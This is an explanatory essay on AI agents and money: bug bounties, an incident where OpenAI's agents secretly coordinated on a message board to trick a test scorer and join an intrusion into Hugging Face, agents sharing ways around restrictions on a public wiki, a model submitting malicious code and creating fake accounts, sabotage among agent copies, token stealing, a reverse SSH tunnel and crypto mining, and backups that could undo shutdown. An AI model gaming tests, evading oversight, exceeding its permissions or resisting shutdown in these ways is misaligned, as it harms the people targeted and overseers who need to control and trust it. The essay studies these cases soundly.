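An agent could also add a vulnerability to a program and then collect the bounty for finding it. Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so the agent could submit the code from one account and report the vulnerability from another. Arrow noted a similar problem with insurance, where a policy that pays more than a building is worth gives the owner a reason to burn it down.

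Suppose planting a flaw also costs $50, and 5 percent of planted flaws get past the maintainer's reviewers. The expected reward is $200, compared with $80 for an honest search. Planting loses money only if fewer than 1.25 percent get through. A higher bounty lowers that threshold, so a maintainer that raises its bounty should also improve its code review. It could refuse to pay for flaws in recent code, but that would leave new code less protected, and a cheat could wait until the planted flaw was old enough to qualify.

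Some agents have already submitted harmful code without being offered a bounty. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. An agent that can do this could also plant a flaw from one account and report it from another.

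### Resale

The seller still has the information after selling it, so it can offer the same vulnerability to a thief after the maintainer pays. Neither escrow nor secure hardware prevents this. A buyer can also resell it, as Arrow pointed out about information in general, so the seller should check that the buyer represents the maintainer.

The maintainer's best protection is to release a repair quickly, because the flaw loses most of its value to thieves once users install the repair. The maintainer could also pay $2,500 on delivery and $2,500 after the repair is out, if nobody has used the flaw by then. This gives the seller a reason to keep quiet, but it could also punish an honest seller, because when several agents can find the same flaw within days, an attack doesn't prove that the seller leaked it.

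## Cooperation without payment in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries with one another without payment, unlike the seller's agent in the hypothetical sale, which kept its discovery secret until it was sure of the money. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a test, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave notes. Within five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

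The machines in Smith's Contract Net also shared work without money, but they followed rules Smith had designed for that purpose, whereas nobody designed rules for the agents on this message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. There was too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the intrusion. They warn that its analysis tended to favour the agents. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

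Neither report records a payment from one agent to another. Wijk and colleagues did find a few barter deals, which made up a very small part of the activity. In one, an agent asked another to run a background program for it and offered to do the same in return.

### What the agents wanted

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Some of its tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

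The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed a scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they set out to trick it. Most of the agents that joined the intrusion were trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

### Requests, offers and credit

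The first message on the board asked for ideas about a task that its sender had decided was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues sorted the traffic up to 13 July by the words that opened each message:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results and offers | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
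| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Agents often said what they were working on and how much of their computing budget remained. In one exchange, an agent asked for a technique that another agent had apparently developed. The second agent replied that its technique wouldn't fit the task, but offered to review the first agent's work.

Some agents offered to credit others for their work. On 9 July, a newcomer with the same task as the board's founder asked for the founder's notes and promised to credit the founder and collaborate. The founder sent the notes, reasoning that the newcomer had a large budget left and could take over the research. It didn't mention the credit in its reasoning. Neither report describes anyone keeping a tally of credit or using it to get anything, so it seems to have been closer to thanks than to payment.

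### Assignments and recruiters

The newcomer soon complained about "too many duplicate efforts" and began telling other agents what to work on. Many of them accepted its decisions, whereas the four copies of one model in the thought experiment had no obvious way to decide which of them should search. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also passed parts of their work on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

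The agents also developed rules for shared work. A project could have an "owner", and other agents could post a "hold" or a "veto". In one case, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because the rules allowed only the owner to replace the file. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, then announced a countdown. No one objected, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

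The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a hold, and suspected recklessness or malice.

An assignment specifies which agent should do a job but, unlike a bid, doesn't show what that agent would lose by doing it. The coordinator partly made up for this by appointing recruiters, who looked for agents with little to lose.

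### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Others could produce results only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Recruiters for these experiments approached agents that had nearly used up their budgets or thought they had already disqualified themselves. A market would probably have chosen the same volunteers, because they would have accepted the lowest price.

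A simple calculation shows why an agent might agree. Suppose an experiment is certain to cost the volunteer its remaining chance p of passing, but raises the chances of n other agents by g each. If the volunteer gives another agent's success a fraction w of the weight it gives its own, it should agree when

w > p / (ng)

An agent with a 2 percent chance of passing would give up that chance to raise 300 others' chances by a tenth of a percentage point each if it valued each of their successes at least about 7 percent as much as its own. If its chance were 50 percent, it would have to value each of their successes at 167 percent of its own, so even an agent that valued every success equally would refuse.

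The agents' reasoning sometimes resembled this calculation. One had a very large budget left but thought it had already disqualified itself. It worried about giving up its chance, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that first suggested collecting information about the scorer prepared its own experiment but removed it minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit.

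Recruiters also applied pressure. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to postpone it for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness required it to go ahead. It apparently ran the experiment, although Wijk and colleagues aren't certain.

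At least one agent that volunteered seems to have lost its run. It agreed to try something that might cause a crash, announced the attempt and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the attempt.

### Why agents joined the intrusion

Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The agents gave almost four reasons each on average.

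| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

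The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and agents that joined at the peak may differ from those that started the intrusion. Still, the gap between 97 and 21 is large. Most of these agents expected to benefit from what the group learned, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

This makes the lack of free-riding more surprising. An agent could have worked only on its own task and waited for others to defeat the scorer, since any solution would appear on the board. A small share of agents stuck to their own tasks, and agents generally preferred work that would also help them. But Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents leaving the general work to others or trying to divert them to their own tasks. Newcomers often joined a project without thinking much about whether it would help them.

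### Shared goals, training or identical models?

The agents probably exchanged most of the information because they shared a goal. They thought they all faced the same scorer, a trick that worked for one could work for the rest, and one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. An agent therefore lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery.

Agents can cooperate very differently when they compete for the same reward. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 maths problems, each of which left the pool once an agent had solved it. When one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker, the method spread, and the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. But 24 percent of the agents protested, for example by reporting the cheating or warning their peers, while 5 percent hesitated and then cheated because they were losing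 to cheaters. In OpenAI's transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. The two cases are hard to compare directly because DeepMind used a different model, explicitly banned cheating and gave its agents a channel for complaints.

Agents running on the same model don't necessarily cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies began sabotaging one another's work, although copies of Claude Mythos 5 eventually agreed to a truce in 98 percent of runs.

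Similarity between agents can still make cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, possibly because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Similarity can also spread mistakes, which may be why so many agents wrongly believed that OpenAI was running a check.

Training may explain why the agents so readily took orders from strangers. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they continued to cooperate when the tool was missing. About 95 percent of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. During one of the model's training runs, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. That fits OpenAI's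 explanation, but neither report compares the model with a similar one without this training.

Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, during the British safety evaluation in which one of them attacked a software project. Anthropic may use similar training, or agents may learn to work together because it helps them succeed. Anderson would find the second possibility more worrying, since removing one kind of training wouldn't fix it.

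The belief that a task was already lost explains many of the sacrifices, but not the whole effort. Some of the most active agents had large budgets left and spent them on general research. The coordinator thought it had disqualified itself, but it was looking for a way to undo the disqualification, so it still had something to gain.

### Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents

Agents can also divide work without pay when they have permission. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Anthropic's account mentions no payments or bounties.

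Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

However, the independent agents were confined to the core code, while the team found about half of its vulnerabilities elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability, so the experiment doesn't show that the forum made agents more efficient. The team's agents could still choose their own areas, build tools and specialise without a manager or a price. The two searches had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so a company might do well to use both methods.

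The work of finding vulnerabilities is easy to divide, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together. Agents using two older models often abandoned work that conflicted with someone else's. Those using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of one another's files. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

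### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already used a public website in a similar way. During a test that involved looking things up on the web, agents used DseWiki, an obscure German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit, to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) credits the discovery to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

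Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, and Fortune (2026) says the activity lasted about two months. OpenAI told Reuters that it had nothing to do with the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered.

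The wiki is further evidence that agents will share answers without being promised anything. Agents posted an average of only about five messages under each name, too few to build much of a reputation, so most agents probably weren't helping in the hope of a later favour.

### Why agents began signing their messages

On the Hugging Face message board, anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another agent worried that someone might do the same on purpose.

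Within about half an hour, an agent introduced digital signatures. It created a pair of linked keys, kept one secret and published the other. It signed its messages with the secret key, and anyone could use the public key to check that the signer held the secret key and that nobody had altered the text. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages. One of them intended to sign only important messages, such as permission to go ahead with a plan.

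A signature proves that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder is. On this board, nothing tied a key to an agent before the agent published the key. A signature also helps only if somebody checks it, and at least one agent seems to have followed a signed order without checking the signature.

The agents had managed without signatures for more than four days, because posting a tip under the wrong name does little harm. A payment system would have needed signatures from the start. Without them, if a solver had earned 10 credits, any agent could post a message in the solver's name giving those credits to someone else. x402 prevents this by requiring a signature from the buyer's wallet for each payment.

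Even if messages were signed, the solver could give the same 10 credits to two agents in separate messages, so the board would also need a shared record of balances.

### Would payments have left a clearer trail?

The investigators had the messages, records of most of the agents' actions, and the agents' written reasoning. These reveal far more about who was giving orders and why than a payment record would have, since it would have shown only who paid whom, when and how much.

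OpenAI also had some warning before the intrusion. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test, and staff traced the alert to agents using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand how significant the messages were.

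Payments might have been easier to act on than the agents' notes, because an agent taking a test has no good reason to pay another agent. Software could have blocked every transfer without interpreting thousands of cryptic notes. This would work only if the money moved through a system OpenAI controlled. If the agents had invented their own credits, they would have recorded them on the same board that people had already failed to take seriously. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion.

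### Would payments have been a stronger motive?

All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so a payment between them would only have moved OpenAI's money from one of its accounts to another, and a volunteer couldn't have spent its fee after its run ended. In the experiments described earlier, promises of money did little to improve models' work, while a bigger computing budget could help. Extra computing budget would therefore have been a more useful reward, but neither report describes agents transferring it to one another.

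Payment also wouldn't have removed the temptation to free-ride. Suppose a pass is worth $100. In the earlier example, a volunteer with a 2 percent chance of passing would give up $2 of expected value, while each of the 300 others would gain 10 cents. The others could cover the $2 by paying less than a cent each. But if the result appears on an open board, each agent does better by letting the others pay.

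Rewards for individual contributions could have made the agents less willing to share. Anderson warns that rewarding each agent during training for its own contribution to a team could teach agents to free-ride, exaggerate their part or hide their work from teammates. The agents on the board had little reason to do any of this, but if each discovery had earned a bounty, they might have kept their findings secret until someone paid.

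Prices would have been more useful for rationing resources the agents could use up. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. OpenAI had a similar problem on 4 July, when heavy use by agents brought down the internal service that hosted an earlier message board. Even a tiny fee per request, charged against each agent's budget, would have given the agents a reason to send fewer.

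Payment would also have mattered more if the agents on the board had needed help from agents with different goals. An agent with a solvable task had little use for a way around the scorer, so a recruiter would have had to offer it something else. Removing the means to pay would have changed very little among agents that already wanted the same thing.

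## Agents that must earn money to keep running

OpenAI paid the computing costs of the agents on the Hugging Face message board whether or not they passed their test. Other researchers and companies have built agents that stop when their money runs out. Su warned that a capable agent of this kind could learn to protect itself against shutdown.

Discussions of such agents often mix up three claims: that an agent can cover its own running costs, that it wants to keep running, and that nobody can switch it off. Each can be true without the others. For example, a parking meter earns more than it costs to run but doesn't want anything, and a computer worm can be hard to stop even if it earns no money.

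### A small economy that runs on energy

In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang put agents in simulated worlds where they needed energy to keep running. Each world had six agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. An agent that ran out of energy dropped out permanently.

The only way to create new energy is to solve puzzles from Google's hacking competitions. Three puzzles come up each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and software checks the answers. Agents can also send messages, elect a leader and give one another energy. If an agent has E units, makes q model calls, earns w, receives r and gives away g, its balance the next day is

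E − 3 − 0.08q + w + r − g

Zhang and Shang ran 24 of these worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models, though they don't name the versions. In six worlds of the main comparison, the elected leader decided who got each puzzle. In six others, the agents held the same elections, but software assigned the puzzles at random.

In these 12 worlds, the agents made 86 transfers totaling 135 units. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. Two worlds had no transfers. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans, but they counted a loan only if the borrower paid something back within a day, so the count leaves out loans that were never repaid.

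Agents also traded votes for work. Zhang and Shang confirmed eight cases in which an agent voted for the winning candidate and got the puzzle it had been promised. Another candidate wrote, "Back me for leader. You get one of the 3 task slots", but after winning, it gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted that it had broken its promise.

Leaders who controlled the work increased inequality among the agents by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines inequality in work and in energy. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in 40 tries. These leaders gave themselves more of the puzzles, but they also left fewer days with no work assigned, and the longest time an agent went without work fell by about a day and a half.

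### The agents ran out of energy anyway

The trades didn't make these economies self-supporting. In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved only 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, or about 1.2 units per agent for each day it was active. They each spent about 4.9 units a day, which included the use of 23 model calls, so they earned about a quarter of what they spent. The average agent lasted 11 days, mostly on the energy it started with.

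The agents had enough work available to support themselves. Together, the six used about 29 units a day, so solving one 34-unit puzzle a day would have supported them all. The transfers mainly redistributed a shrinking supply, and stronger models might have needed fewer rescues.

### What the instructions already implied

Zhang and Shang gave the agents the means to lend energy and trade votes but didn't tell them to do either. The instructions did include a sentence about surviving. When they removed that sentence in four worlds, rescues were about as common as before, and all the agents still ran out of energy. This doesn't show that models value survival for its own sake, because the rules about dropping out hadn't changed, and an agent that drops out can't solve puzzles.

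In another four worlds, the agents still had energy balances, but reaching zero had no effect. These worlds had 1 transfer and no rescues, compared with 41 transfers and 12 rescues in the matching worlds. As in Su's experiment, real resources affected the agents' behavior more than words about them did.

The agents continued to compete for work even when energy had no use. Candidates made 36 promises of puzzles, compared with 9 in the matching worlds. Part of the increase may be due to agents having more time to make promises, because they all now lasted the full 25 days. Nearly all of the drop in transfers came from the GPT worlds, and all of the increase in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. With only two worlds for each model family, it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

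Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no puzzles. The agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders who chose supplies for the group, but they gave one another nothing. Zhang and Shang take this as a sign that trade depends on productive work. But all six agents reached a separate limit on model calls while they still had energy, so perhaps none of them needed help.

### Five agents and a shared pool of tokens

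*The agents, they just want to talk* (snats, September 2026) describes a smaller experiment, an attempt to reproduce the cooperation in the Hugging Face case with five GPT-5.6 agents. Each agent could write only a limited number of tokens unless it took more from a common pool. The agents' instructions were to wait for a task, which never came, and their objective was "to live as long as possible".

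In one run, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool held 2,000. The pool gained 1,000 tokens after the first minute and then every five minutes. The agents raced to claim tokens from the pool but later left notes for one another and tried to cooperate.

For another run, snats gave each agent only 2,000 tokens and made them all sign their messages in one shared file. The agents emptied the pool and then began taking tokens from one another, including 1,750 in one case. A mistake in the tool made this possible, and the instructions never mentioned that agents could do it. After seeing the agents steal, snats left the mistake in.

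snats calls the result a tragedy of the commons, but that isn't quite right, because overuse didn't damage the resource. The pool refilled on a schedule however much the agents took, so holding back would only have left more for the others. The waste was in the competition itself. In the first run, the regular refills came to 40 tokens per agent per minute, and every message and line of reasoning used some up. The agents could probably have lasted longer by writing less.

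This was one person's experiment, on one model and a small personal budget. The second run also changed the names, the message system and the starting tokens at once, so it isn't clear which change led to the stealing. The transcripts are good evidence that models can behave this way when told to live as long as possible, but they don't show how often it happens.

### OpenLife: six agents on the open internet

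In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to have agents earn real money. The six agents ran on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and could use the web, write software and publish their work. They started with a balance of $600. The software deducted the cost of every model call, and the agents would stop running if the money ran out.

No agent earned enough to keep running. On 9 May, the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents running. The first income came on the 85th day, when a stranger paid $5, enough for eight hours at that rate, for a book of essays that an agent named sami had compiled.

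Part of the problem was that websites are built for people. Many require a phone number or a test designed to keep software out, so the researchers had to create accounts for the agents. Masumori and colleagues also found that the models were much better at solving a problem someone gave them than at finding problems worth solving. Stronger models released since then may be better at finding customers.

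Keeping an agent running was also expensive, even before it did any work. At first, the software woke the agent every five minutes, and each waking cost a few cents. At 3 cents each, 288 wakings a day would cost $8.64. Waking it less often solved much of this problem. An owner can also store an agent for almost nothing and restart it when there is work, which gives it an advantage over a person.

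### Truth Terminal and the Automaton

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous in 2024, ran a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 BBC article that called it a crypto millionaire. They note that most agents of this kind rely on a single source of income, usually a meme token, and that a change in a platform's rules could cut off that income. A token windfall could pay for years of computing, but it is poor evidence that an agent can earn a steady income from customers.

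In 2026, a project called Conway released the Automaton, a template for agents that have to support themselves. According to the crypto newsletter Bankless, the Automaton's software checks its wallet as well as its tasks, spends less when the balance is low, and stops running when it reaches zero. Conway also sells the servers these agents run on, so it can make money from agents that never earn anything, as long as their owners keep adding funds.

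Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, says he has created the first AI that "earns its own existence". Blockworks' *Thursday links* reports that the AI's wallet held 42.17 USDC, which would last less than three days at $15 a day. Wen suggested that the AI could start a business or bet on prediction markets if the money ran out. The balance alone doesn't show whether the AI had earned any of the money.

### How many jobs an agent needs to break even

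Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when its expected income at least covers its model calls, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. For an agent that sells small jobs, the number of jobs it needs each day is

n = F / (sp − c)

An agent spends F each day regardless of sales. Buyers accept and pay for a share s of its jobs, at a price p per job, and each job it does costs c in model usage. If sp is less than c, the agent loses money on the average job, so doing more jobs increases its losses.

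The translation agent from earlier charges $4.00 for a job and spends 60 cents on the model, which leaves $3.40. If it also spends $1 a day on a server and $5 a day on model calls to look for work, and buyers accept everything, it needs 6 / 3.40, or about 1.8, jobs a day to break even.

Buyers won't accept all of an agent's work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Qu and colleagues report a 2025 top score of 2.5 percent, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Those projects are harder than translating product descriptions, so the table uses the two scores only as examples of a low and a moderate acceptance rate.

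| Jobs accepted | Price per job | Model cost per job | Other costs per day | Jobs needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $4.00 | $0.60 | $6.00 | no number is enough |
| 41.3% | $4.00 | $0.60 | $6.00 | 5.7 |
| 41.3%, after model prices halve | $4.00 | $0.30 | $3.50 | 2.6 |
| 41.3%, after job prices halve too | $2.00 | $0.30 | $3.50 | 6.7 |

If the price of a translation stays at $4.00, cheaper models cut the number of jobs the agent needs to cover its costs by more than half. But they also cut the costs of every rival translation agent, and competition will tend to bring the price down. If the price halves as well, the agent needs more jobs than it did at the start, because its server still costs $1. Falling model prices therefore help an agent most when it offers something its rivals can't.

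The published figures for real agents are rough. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for the model MiniMax M2.5. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $28.57 a day. Together, these figures imply a profit of $4.57 a day before server costs, but they come from different systems, and the income figure comes from a LinkedIn post about a single week. Sami earned $5 over 85 days, or about 6 cents a day, so a daily cost of $15 would have to fall by more than 99 percent for sami to break even.

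An agent that can't cover its costs honestly might also try crime. Weighing income against costs can make theft look profitable, as it did in Anthropic's simulated attacks on smart contracts. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for steady income could drift into spam or fraud, even if its developer meant it to do legal work. They expect safety training to reduce this risk but not remove it.

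### Does an agent want to keep running?

People who propose self-funding agents disagree about whether machines have their own drive to survive. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to pay for their own computing and electricity, but holds that they have no such drive and that people have to give them goals. Masumori and colleagues think that models may already have some tendency to preserve themselves, citing an earlier simulation in which agents short of resources sometimes attacked competitors instead of doing their assigned task.

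*OpenLife* can't settle the question, because its researchers encouraged the behaviour they were studying. The software they started with included a rule against agents pursuing self-preservation or acquiring resources. In late April, the researchers removed this rule and described each agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then did far more unprompted. The researchers made other changes around the same time and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects.

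An agent that tries to survive because it was instructed to may not want anything, but it could still resist a shutdown. If an agent sought money when neither its instructions nor its task gave it a reason to, that would be better evidence of a drive for money.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

A model called ROME mined cryptocurrency during training. In mining, computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. ROME didn't have to earn money to keep running, because its developers were paying for the computers, but many people thought it did when the news spread in March 2026.

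*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the original account. Early one morning, Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in. But the alerts kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in which an agent was running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside computer in. None of the prompts included instructions to mine or open a tunnel.

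Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals", meaning aims, such as getting money, that would help with almost any other aim. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* instead described the mining as a side effect of training that rewarded the agent for high scores. *Let It Flow* uses the phrase "instrumental side effects", which could support either reading. The paper doesn't explain how mining could have raised the agent's score, and its account mentions no wallet or coins.

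A post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, went further and said the agent had decided that money would help it complete its task. Commenters objected that the paper describes no such reasoning. One also noticed that the paper describes the incident in a part about preparing training data. The agent may therefore have been another model that was producing training examples for ROME.

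Another commenter quoted a follow-up statement, which they attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model was asked to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy. It went beyond its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that it would have something suspicious to investigate. If so, the model was making up evidence for its task, not trying to earn money.

An outside attack is also possible. A reply to sfv's post in *sfv's Shortform* suggests the agent may have installed a malicious software package. A tunnel into Alibaba's network would greatly help an outsider looking for computers to mine on, but it would be of little use to an agent already inside.

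The simulated miner explains the mining but not the tunnel, while the malicious package could explain both. In either case, the agent need not have wanted money. The prompts and full logs would probably show which explanation is right, if either is. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions. Until more evidence comes out, the case is a good reason to monitor what agents do with their computers, but weak evidence that models seek money on their own.

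### Can anyone switch it off?

An agent that pays its own bills can still be easy to stop. Qu and colleagues place such an agent at the second of four levels of independence. It no longer needs a sponsor's money, but the company whose server it runs on can close its account whatever its balance, and the company that supplies its model can cut it off. The *OpenLife* researchers can halt any of their agents, and limits on an agent's wallet can stop it from buying more computing power.

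At the next level, an agent can rent new servers and copy itself onto them. It survives if it starts new copies faster than others can take them down. An agent with ten copies that loses two a day and starts one is gone in ten days, but if it starts three a day, the number of copies grows. At the top level, it can also rewrite its own code and methods to get around people's attempts to stop it.

Each copy of an agent costs money to run. If an agent loses $3 a day, it and a similar copy will together lose about $6, so they will run out of money sooner unless they find new customers or somebody else pays. A copy on a hijacked computer avoids this cost, which is why malware can spread without any income.

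The agents in *OpenLife* designed a system called Escape Pod for moving to a new computer. If an agent's computer fails, the other agents have to agree that it is dead before an encrypted copy can start elsewhere. This backup is useful after an accident, but it could also undo a deliberate shutdown if the agents can't tell the shutdown from an accident or choose to ignore the difference.

Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which all the copies share a wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a share of their surplus. Developers can profit from keeping some control this way, so Qu and colleagues expect them to adopt these arrangements before they release fully independent agents. A developer who controls the shared wallet can also empty it to stop the copies from buying more computing, but this doesn't work if each copy has its own wallet and model.

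## Spending limits and responsibility for an agent's payments

Emptying an agent's wallet stops all its spending, but most principals want their agents to keep buying within limits. The furniture importer might give her agent $100 and an hour to get her product descriptions translated. She has to decide which payments it can make without her approval and needs to know who bears the loss if it makes a bad one.

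### Budgets, permissions and lists of recipients

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a payment service for agents called AgentCore Payments. AWS's *Agents that transact* explains that the developer connects the agent to a wallet from Coinbase or from Privy, which Stripe owns. The user funds the wallet and authorises the agent to use it. AWS's software then pays sellers through x402 without asking the user each time. Developers can trace every payment in the same logs that record the agent's other actions.

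The main limit applies to a session, a period during which the agent may pay. The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* lasts 60 minutes and has a budget of $100. AWS refuses further payments once the time or budget runs out. The budget is optional, so a developer can set only a time limit.

A session limit doesn't cap how much an agent can spend in a day. If the importer's software opened a new $100 session every hour, her agent could spend $2,400 a day without exceeding the session limit. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent that, and Stablecoin Insider's *How to Set Spend Limits for an AI Agent USDC Wallet* (2026) recommends combining it with a limit on each payment.

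AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* recommends, as Airre and Lijour do, that software outside the model enforce the limits, because a model might mistake some text for permission to spend or might pay twice after an unexpected retry.

Stripe's accounts for agents, which launched on 21 October 2026 according to Stablecoin Insider's *AI Agents*, have a stricter default. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* lists what an agent can do: check balances, convert currencies, set up recipients, and send or transfer money. A business grants permission for each separately, so an agent that reports balances doesn't need the power to spend them. A person has to approve every action that moves real money unless the business changes the setting.

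When a user connects an agent by logging in to Stripe, the agent's access ends after 14 days, and the user or an administrator can revoke it earlier. Revoking access for one account doesn't revoke it for others. Stripe also issues keys to agents that need lasting access, and a business has to remember to revoke those.

Circle's wallets can also restrict who receives money. If the importer allows payments to only five translation companies, a thief who fools her agent can't get even a small payment sent to his own address.

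How well all these limits work depends on who can change them. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* that researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale found that human approval of a wallet's limits can fail.

### Should a person approve every payment?

PolicyLayer, which sells software that enforces spending limits, argues that approving every payment defeats the purpose of automation and that a person can't keep up with an agent that pays often. The arithmetic supports this for small purchases. If the importer took five seconds to approve each of 5,000 requests at a fifth of a cent apiece, she would spend almost seven hours approving $10 in payments.

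PolicyLayer also points out that a person can be tricked into approving a bad payment, which is a reason to have limits as well as approvals. Approvals can still help if there are few of them, because a person will probably read two requests a day but won't read 5,000.

The importer could approve a budget for small purchases and individually approve unusual payments, such as those above $5 or to a new seller. If she caps small purchases at $20 a day and reads the logs once a week, a mistake can cost her at most $140 in small payments before she has a chance to notice it. Reading the logs daily would reduce that to $20.

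European payment rules make a similar compromise for human shoppers. Banks generally have to check a customer's identity in two ways before an online payment, but they can skip the check for payments of up to €30. They have to check again once the skipped payments total more than €100 or, if the bank counts payments instead, after five in a row.

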